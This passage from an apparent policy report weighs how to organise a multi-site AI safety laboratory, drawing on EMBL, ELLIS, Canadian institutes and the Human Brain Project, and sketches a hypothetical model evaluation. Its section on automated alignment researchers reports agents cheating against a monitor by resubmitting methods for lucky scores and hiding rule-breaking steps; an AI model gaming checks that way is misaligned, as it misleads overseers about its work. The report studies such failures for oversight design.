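|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 12 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 4 |
| 6,000 | 0 | 2 |
| 12,000 | 0 | 1 |

The two arrangements handle small jobs equally well. When each separate cluster runs a job that needs 3,000 processors, it leaves 1,000 idle, and the laboratory cannot readily combine the 3,000 idle processors to run a fourth job. A tightly linked job that needs 6,000 processors cannot readily run on the separate clusters, although the laboratory owns 12,000.

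Sometimes a team asks for 6,000 processors only to finish sooner, and could instead use 4,000 and take about 50% longer. Engineers can also let distant clusters run independently for longer before they exchange results. But this changes how the model learns, which is a drawback when testing whether a safety method works under the conditions that companies use.

This matters mainly for research on training methods, which teams have to check on larger models too. Chen and colleagues began to do this by running their system for a week on models with 32 and 72 billion weights, but they did not repeat their work on an open-weight model the size of the largest ones.

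Embedded evaluators can avoid some of this expense. METR does not have to recreate OpenAI's largest training run, because OpenAI will let it examine saved copies of the model and records of what the model did. OpenAI also supplies the compute for Transluce's tests. These arrangements give a small organisation evidence it could never afford to produce itself, but OpenAI can limit an experiment by deciding how much computing time to provide.

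Researchers do not need to live near the large cluster, because they can send jobs to it from any site, as scientists in Montreal do with a machine in Quebec City. A laboratory could therefore have many sites and one main computer, if the governments that paid for it were willing to let one country host the machine.

### Long plans and frequent releases

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, with four other numbered versions in between, according to Epoch AI. That is about one version every seven weeks. At that rate, OpenAI would release 28 versions in the four years between reviews of an EMBL unit.

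Many of those versions would be minor, and a laboratory would not have to start again after each one. But AI models have changed greatly within a single EMBL plan. The current five-year programme began in 2022, more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. A safety laboratory that had fixed its projects then would have chosen them before seeing the models it was supposed to make safe.

A long-term plan does less harm when it guarantees funding but leaves the research topics open, as Canada's AI chairs do. Rules that slow change are a greater danger. EMBL, for example, needs a unanimous vote of its member states to alter its programme, which would be a poor way to respond to an unexpected fault in a new model.

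Equipment and contracts take time too, as the delays to Canada's shared clusters showed. Transluce's first project inside OpenAI lasts six weeks, not counting the time spent negotiating its terms, which is nearly the average interval between the GPT releases. A laboratory that had to negotiate new terms for each model would often publish results after the next version had come out. Standing agreements and a team free to start at once would matter more than a detailed five-year schedule.

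Amodei's case for slowing down implies an even tighter timetable. According to The Indian Express, he argued in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. If he is right, a laboratory that needed three years to agree a treaty and put up a building might miss the period when it would be most useful. His forecast may be wrong, and as head of an AI company he is not a neutral judge. The law he has since proposed would limit the speed of AI development, giving slower institutions more time to contribute.

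Patient research is still worthwhile when companies release new models quickly. A better way to detect deception could remain useful through many generations of models, and a group may need years to find one. The difficulty is that the same laboratory would need both people who can spend five years on one problem and people who can drop what they are doing when a company offers a new model for testing.

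### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems may soon do some of this research themselves. In August 2026 Chen and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, reported on agents that look for training methods to correct a model's faults. They called the agents automated alignment researchers and built them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

The ten faults included deception, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations and hallucination, in which a model makes claims its source does not support. The agents also worked on sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. The other three faults were complying with disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in documents, and sounding confident about things the model does not know.

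For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and submitted its code to another AI system, which checked for cheating. If the code passed, the agent trained the faulty model and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's code and scores, so they could build on each other's ideas.

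The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed. If a model behaved well on 60 per cent of a test before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, though its ordinary average would be 53 per cent. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

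The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

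The comparison favoured the agents because they could learn from each score and try again, while the human researchers had only one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct contest. A fairer comparison would give people the same 48 hours and feedback as the agents.

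Most of the target models were small, and every fault already had a public test. In one early trial on a company model, agents trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it scored almost as well as the released version, but only on the ten faults in the study. The monitoring system caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but any cheating that the monitor missed would remain in the results.

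If the agents keep improving, a laboratory will have less reason to choose a city for its supply of researchers. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the study paid people $150 an hour. Five agents running for two full days would cost less than $1,000, not counting the processors that train the models. A small team in a city with few AI specialists could test as many ideas as a large group in London, if someone had already worked out how to score them.

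Much alignment research lacks such a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important tasks in the field are vague and hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A laboratory might then be wrongly confident that a model was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing faults that tests could measure, so their success does not answer the objection.

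Investigators have already run into this difficulty outside a controlled study. After a security incident in July, two METR employees and another researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents because there was so much material to examine. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The work therefore still required someone who knew enough to catch those mistakes.

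Automation therefore weakens the case for placing a site near a large pool of people who can run well-defined experiments. It has much less effect on the case for placing one near experienced researchers who can decide what to measure and recognise a bad result. These researchers are scarcer, and a laboratory that depended on a handful of them would have a strong reason to open a site where they already live.

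## Which features would transfer to an AI safety laboratory

EMBL, ELLIS and Canada's institutes all connect researchers in several cities, but they differ in who hires the researchers and who can close a site.

| | EMBL | ELLIS | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | EMBL | Universities and institutes | Mostly universities |
| Source of money | Member states, plus grants | Host institutions, plus grants | Federal government for about half of the institutes' revenue; provinces, companies and fees for the rest |
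| Who appoints researchers | EMBL, after outside experts endorse the choice | Hosts hire; ELLIS awards titles | Universities hire; CIFAR appoints chairs |
| Who can close or shrink a site | The Council and the Director General | The hosts; ELLIS can only withdraw its name | Each institute's board, or a funder that stops paying |
| Shared facilities | Laboratory services and databases for all sites | None of its own | Three computing clusters, each with some time for outsiders |
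| Outside review | Each unit about every four years, with a published summary | Each unit every five years, unpublished | Each chair after five years |
| Training | One PhD programme for all sites | PhD students with supervisors in two countries | Chairs' own students, plus summer schools |
| Strength of evidence | Moderate: frank outside reviews, no comparison group | Weak: mostly ELLIS's own counts | Moderate: a federal evaluation that relied on people with a stake |

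The entry on closing EMBL sites is partly an inference. EMBL's Council decides whether to set up groups and facilities outside Heidelberg, so it presumably also decides whether to close them.

In all three cases, outside scientists help select researchers, who then largely choose their own topics. Shared students, fellowships and small grants provide much of the connection between cities. Few of these researchers have to answer questions by deadlines set by others, whereas a team testing unreleased AI models would have to do so all the time.

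The differences matter most when an institution and a site disagree. EMBL could give its Rome site a new subject, while ELLIS can only withdraw its name and CIFAR can only withdraw an award. A safety laboratory would need authority like EMBL's over security and urgent tests, but could do much of its research on open-weight models without it.

### Features that would transfer

Core funding would transfer almost unchanged. As at EMBL, it would let groups in different cities start joint projects quickly, and it would give them less reason to seek money from the companies whose models they study. The one addition is that it would have to guarantee each group processor time as well as salaries, because otherwise groups would have to compete for the compute to run every experiment.

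Regular outside review would transfer too. EMBL's panels told its managers that the Rome site was too small and that Hamburg might lose its core of group leaders, problems the managers had reasons to play down. Reviewing a research programme every four years is reasonable even in a fast-moving field, because the panel judges the people and their methods as well as the latest results. A safety laboratory would need a stricter rule on conflicts of interest than CIFAR had when it let scientists from Google and Microsoft help select its first chairs. It would also need a few reviewers with clearance to assess work on confidential models.

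Joint PhD supervision would suit research on open-weight models. It would work badly for confidential tests, because a student has to publish a thesis and discuss the work freely with both supervisors. A laboratory could keep PhD students off those tests.

### Features that would need changes

Few pieces of AI equipment tie researchers to one city the way the synchrotron in Hamburg does. The nearest equivalent is the AI companies' own premises, because some evidence never leaves them. Choosing sites for their facilities would therefore justify an office near the companies and a single secure computing centre, but not a separate city for each research subject. More than one site should also do testing, because a second team may catch the first team's mistakes.

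A multi-year budget would give a laboratory the security to hire people and order equipment. In Canada, managers and others whom ISED interviewed wanted longer federal funding periods and more freedom in how they spent the money. The laboratory would do better without EMBL's rule that changes to its scientific programme must be unanimous. Member states could instead fix the total budget for five years and let the director move, say, a fifth of it between subjects without a vote. They would still control the size of the laboratory, and the director could fund work on a new kind of model without waiting for their next meeting.

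The nine-year limit has spread beyond EMBL. The Nordic EMBL Partnership's four university-hosted institutes give group leaders contracts of five years plus four, with a review in between, so the rule evidently does not require an intergovernmental employer. The Partnership's *EMBL non-tenure model* argues that resources and freedom early in a career attract talented young leaders from abroad. The institutes are defending their own system, but the argument is plausible for people who would otherwise spend those years in someone else's group.

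The case for time-limited contracts is weaker for AI safety. EMBL uses turnover partly to bring in new subjects, whereas some of Canada's chairs moved into AI safety without changing jobs. A time limit also creates a conflict of interest for evaluators. Someone in the eighth year of a nine-year contract may soon need a job at one of the companies whose models the laboratory tests, and would know unpublished weaknesses in its competitors' models. The laboratory could apply the limit to leaders of open research groups and give longer contracts to evaluators, security staff and the engineers who run the computers. Evaluators who leave could agree to wait some months before joining a company whose models they had tested.

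Research awards like Canada's chairs would help a laboratory work with people who won't leave their universities. They cost much less than a full post because the university keeps paying the salary. If the awards were portable, scientists could move to another participating university without losing them. But chairholders can ignore urgent requests, so a safety laboratory could ask each one to set aside several weeks a year for its tests, and get the university's agreement in advance. It would have to pay more than Canada's average of about C$114,000 a year to make that attractive.

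### Features that would not suit the core of a laboratory

Units that depend on their hosts for money should not form the laboratory's core. A university can assign its professors to teaching or close a group to balance its budget, and the laboratory could do little about either. Such units could still be useful as associates that study open-weight models, much as EMBL's partner institutes adopt its methods at their own expense.

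A coordinating body that cannot give orders is also unsuitable as the head of a safety laboratory, though it can be very good at bringing researchers together. In ISED's survey, 83 per cent of chairs said that their involvement with CIFAR had helped them form collaborations with other academics. But if a model broke out of a simulated network at one site, someone would have to stop similar tests at every other site that day, and a coordinating body could only ask the sites to stop.

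### The Human Brain Project

The troubled Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, is a harder test of these judgements. It set out to simulate the human brain on computers. The European Union funded much of the project, which involved 112 institutions. One of its directors called it "a CERN for the brain". Frégnac and Laurent objected in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014) that CERN exists to share large instruments and test well-defined hypotheses, and that neither description fitted the new project.

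They also objected to its management. The European Commission had given most of the power to design and run the project to three scientists and one university, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, where two of the three worked. In 2014 the three scientists planned to drop the project's research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception and thought. The 18 scientists who led that research resigned. An open letter of protest followed in July and had more than 750 signatures by September.

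The project's leader, Henry Markram, said instead that there had been a dispute over money and that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision", according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. But a mediation committee criticised his role in the project. He belonged to every body that made decisions, carried them out or managed the project, and he appointed members of the management team, Pesquisa FAPESP reported.

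EMBL's managers had similar power to change the research subject at its Rome site, but EMBL employed the people there, and its managers answered to member states and outside reviewers. The Human Brain Project's executives tried to redirect laboratories that had their own employers and could leave the project. A safety laboratory should therefore have a strong director who employs the people under their direction, and someone else should appoint the director's reviewers.

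The project's finances support the judgement against units that depend on their hosts. According to Frégnac and Laurent, the Commission was to provide about €430 million of the planned €1 billion, for a core team. Most of the rest was to come from scientists who raised their own grants and then applied for the managers' approval to join. Those who signed the letter pledged not to take part. Research Professional News reported that by March 2015 national funding agencies were reluctant to become partners. The project ended up with €607 million.

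The Human Brain Project took time to reform. Its three-person committee dissolved, and a 22-member board took over the committee's decisions, according to Science|Business' *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*. The project planned a new legal entity to keep any one institution from having too much control (Science|Business, *€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract*). The Human Brain Project (2015) told its funders in a presentation that it had set aside 10 per cent of its core budget for a funding call that brought cognitive neuroscience back. It was also preparing a new system of governance with the heads of CERN, the European Space Agency and the Grenoble synchrotron.

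Even so, the board had not presented its revised goals more than a year after the protest, according to Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015). A large board can restore trust, but a safety laboratory could not wait for such a board to decide how to test a model due for release next month.

The research groups also worked largely separately. The project launched six technical platforms in 2016, and its scientific director said they were "rather independent" at first. In the project's last three years, its teams connected their tools through a shared online service called EBRAINS, adopted common data standards and reorganised some groups around scientific problems. Having to build one product gave them a practical reason to cooperate, though in 2023 a board member still saw no link between the robotics work and the clinical work.

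Assessments of the results differ. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) praise detailed brain atlases, progress towards better epilepsy surgery and more than 3,000 publications. They credit the project with moving away from centralised decisions, but add that the early quarrel still partly divides the field. The Commission, which had paid for much of the project, published their assessment. Yves Frégnac, who had opposed the project's direction for nine years, said in 2023 that he saw only "bits of the brain".

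Distance was at most part of the problem, because the project had also promised something that many neuroscientists thought impossible. A graphene research programme that the Commission chose in the same competition was also a large collaboration. It put the leaders of all its sub-projects on its executive board and had caused little controversy by 2014, though this may only be because its goals were easier to agree on.

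### Limits of the comparison

EMBL, ELLIS and Canada's institutes have all lasted, so studying only them would miss plans that collapsed early, perhaps after adopting the same features. Including the Human Brain Project corrects this bias only slightly, because one failure cannot show how common failure is. The ELLIS plan also failed in part, since governments never paid for the ten large laboratories its founders requested.

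There is also no single-site equivalent of EMBL with the same money and staff to compare it with, so its record can't show whether having six sites helped or hurt its science. Good scientists with secure funding might have done equally well in one city. Methods that work for sharing mice or publishing machine-learning papers may also fail for sharing a secret model that a company can withdraw.

These cases are much better evidence that a feature is possible than that it produces better research. EMBL has operated as one organisation in several cities for half a century, and Canada has funded scientists through a body that doesn't employ them. The reviewers' complaints are also fairly good evidence, because their causes are easy to follow. For example, scientists at a site with six groups have few people to talk to, whatever the site studies.

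A new laboratory could collect better evidence by opening its sites one at a time and recording, before and after each opening, how long tests took and how often groups worked together. It could stop expanding if tests had clearly slowed or groups were clearly working together less often.

### The case for one site

A single site would be faster to set up and run. Its founders would need one agreement with a host government and one building. When a company offered access to a new model, the director could assemble specialists that afternoon, and they could solve problems in person over the following days. The Centre for Future Generations considers close collaboration within in-house teams essential for security and for exchanging ideas quickly.

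Security may be an even better reason. Juijn and colleagues describe a five-level security scale from the American think tank RAND. They would protect most research at the two lowest levels and sensitive work at levels three or four. Level four would probably stop most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Only level five could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations, which RAND assumes have budgets of about $1 billion. A laboratory that held unreleased models from several companies might well attract such an attack. Protecting even one site against it would be hard, and each additional site would add to the difficulty.

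Daily contact also matters, which is partly why reviewers worried about EMBL's smallest sites. People tend to mention failed experiments or half-formed suspicions over lunch that they would not arrange a call to discuss.

The need for one large computing cluster is a weaker argument for a single site, because researchers can use a cluster from another city. Juijn and colleagues, who want all researchers in one place, note that American AI talent is concentrated in California while many data centres are in Arizona.

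### The case for several sites

A laboratory with several sites could hire people who will not move. This matters more in AI safety than in a field with thousands of experienced candidates, because a person who knows how to design a good test may be impossible to replace. The argument applies only to cities where such people already live, so a site in a capital with no relevant researchers would add costs without helping the laboratory hire.

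More sites can also bring more political support, as Spain's and Britain's spending on their EMBL sites suggests. With only one host, the whole laboratory would be exposed to that country's budget, visa rules and politics. When building work stopped in Rome, EMBL could still hire in its other cities.

Independent replication is the best scientific reason for having several sites. In the first joint test by government institutes, it led Singapore to correct its score. But much of the value of replication comes from separate software and separate managers, which two teams in one building could also have. Putting the teams in different cities makes them less likely to copy each other's assumptions, and putting them in different countries makes it harder for one government to suppress an unwelcome result.

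Most of these arguments depend on facts that planners could establish before they signed a lease:

| What to find out | Result that favours one site | Result that favours several |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the researchers they want would move | Most accept an offer in the chosen city | Many refuse, but would join a site nearer home |
| Where companies would let their models go | One outside location at most | Two or more secure locations |
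| Whether governments would pay without hosting a site | Enough of them would | Several would withdraw |
| Whether two teams in one building make the same mistakes | They find each other's errors | They share errors that a distant team finds |

The first question is probably the easiest to answer. Planners could name 100 people they wanted, make each a conditional offer in one city and then ask those who refused whether they would accept in another city. If 80 accepted the first offer, a second site would be hard to justify as a way to recruit talent. If 40 accepted and another 30 would join elsewhere, insisting on one location would lose the laboratory 30 of the 70 people it could have hired.

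On present evidence, having a few sites share one secure computing centre looks like the best compromise. It could reach more people than a single city while limiting the number of places that need expensive protection. That judgement would change if companies refused to let their models leave their own premises, because the secure centre would then be much less useful.

### An illustrative laboratory with three sites

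The following design is hypothetical, and its numbers are only meant to make the choices concrete. The laboratory has 60 research groups and one secure computing centre, built where there is enough land and reliable power. Two of the laboratory's three sites are in different member countries, and the third is near the AI companies in San Francisco.

| | Main site | Second site | San Francisco site |
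|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Groups that test models | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Other research | Training methods, interpretability | Interpretability, theory | Open-weight models |
| Link to the secure centre | Yes | Yes | No |
| Part in confidential tests | Runs the full test | Repeats a sample | Works on company premises |

The smallest site has twice as many groups as EMBL's site in Rome. The San Francisco site has no link to the secure centre, so an intruder there could not use such a link to reach other companies' models.

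If each group had five people on core funding, as at EMBL, the 60 groups would employ 300. EMBL spent roughly €120,000 per full-time person in 2025, counting fellows and trainees. At that rate, the groups would cost €36 million a year. At the €500,000 per person that Juijn and colleagues assumed, they would cost €150 million. The cost depends largely on whether the laboratory pays like a public research institute or tries to compete with AI companies. Neither figure includes computing, buildings, engineers or security staff.

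A nine-year limit on all 60 group leaders would create about seven vacancies a year. The main site would lose three or four leaders a year, the second site two, and the San Francisco site one or two. If the leaders of the 15 testing groups were exempt, the total would fall to five a year.

These averages apply if the leaders' start dates are evenly spaced. A new laboratory that hired all 60 in its first two years would lose about 30 a year for two years, starting nine years after the first hires. It could avoid this by hiring more slowly or by giving some of the first leaders shorter or longer contracts.

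The number of pairs of sites rises faster than the number of sites, since *n* sites make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three sites make 3 pairs, and a fourth would double that to 6. EMBL's six sites make 15 pairs and ELLIS's 52 make 1,326. Nobody has to manage every pair, since EMBL runs many of its shared activities through Heidelberg and most ELLIS units don't need to work with all the others. But if any site might have to share a confidential test with any other, every pair needs compatible software, clearances and rules.

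Even in this small laboratory of 60 groups, 1,116 of the 1,770 possible pairs of groups (63 per cent) would be split between cities. On a single site, every pair could meet without travelling. The director could reduce the need to travel between cities by placing the groups that need each other most in the same city, as reviewers advised EMBL to do in Grenoble.

### One evaluation from proposal to publication

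Suppose a company tells this laboratory that it will release a new model in eight weeks. A group at the main site proposes to test whether the model can break into a simulated corporate network. In a two-page plan, the group defines what result would count as dangerous and specifies that the test should measure the most a determined attacker could achieve. The laboratory's head of evaluation approves the plan within two days.

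A standing agreement covers new models, so the company sends a copy to the secure centre in the first week. If it refused, both testing teams would have to work on the company's servers, where its staff might be able to see the test questions and the model's answers.

Before running anything, the group records its tasks, scoring rules, tools and limit on the length of each attempt. It sends the tasks and scoring rules to the second site, but not its software, so that one team's programming mistakes do not carry over to the other. During the second week, security staff who do not report to the evaluators try to reach the internet from inside the simulated network, and the test can begin only after they fail.

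In the third week, the main site gives the model 200 tasks and ten attempts at each. The second site chooses 40 of those tasks at random and gives the model ten new attempts at each. The two teams then compare their results on those 40 tasks.

Imagine that the model succeeds in 120 of the main site's 400 attempts at them, or 30 per cent, and in 40 per cent of the second site's 400. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points with that many attempts, so the teams exchange their records and read them together. They find that the main site's program had been stopping some long attempts just before they succeeded. The main site corrects the fault and repeats all 2,000 attempts in the fourth week. Without the second team, the laboratory would have understated how dangerous the model was.

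Meanwhile, evaluators from the San Francisco site work inside the company. They check that the version the company plans to release is the one the laboratory tested, because a late round of training could make the test results outdated.

In the fifth week, three outside reviewers with clearance examine the draft report, and the company receives a copy. The company can ask the laboratory to remove trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker, but it cannot change the conclusions. If they disagree about a passage, the laboratory leaves it out and says publicly that it objected, as METR may do under its agreement with Anthropic.

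In the sixth week, the laboratory sends the full report to its member governments and publishes a shorter version that gives both sites' scores, explains the programming fault and marks every passage the company asked to remove. The laboratory keeps the tasks secret so it can reuse them on the next model. The company then has two weeks to add safeguards or postpone the release.
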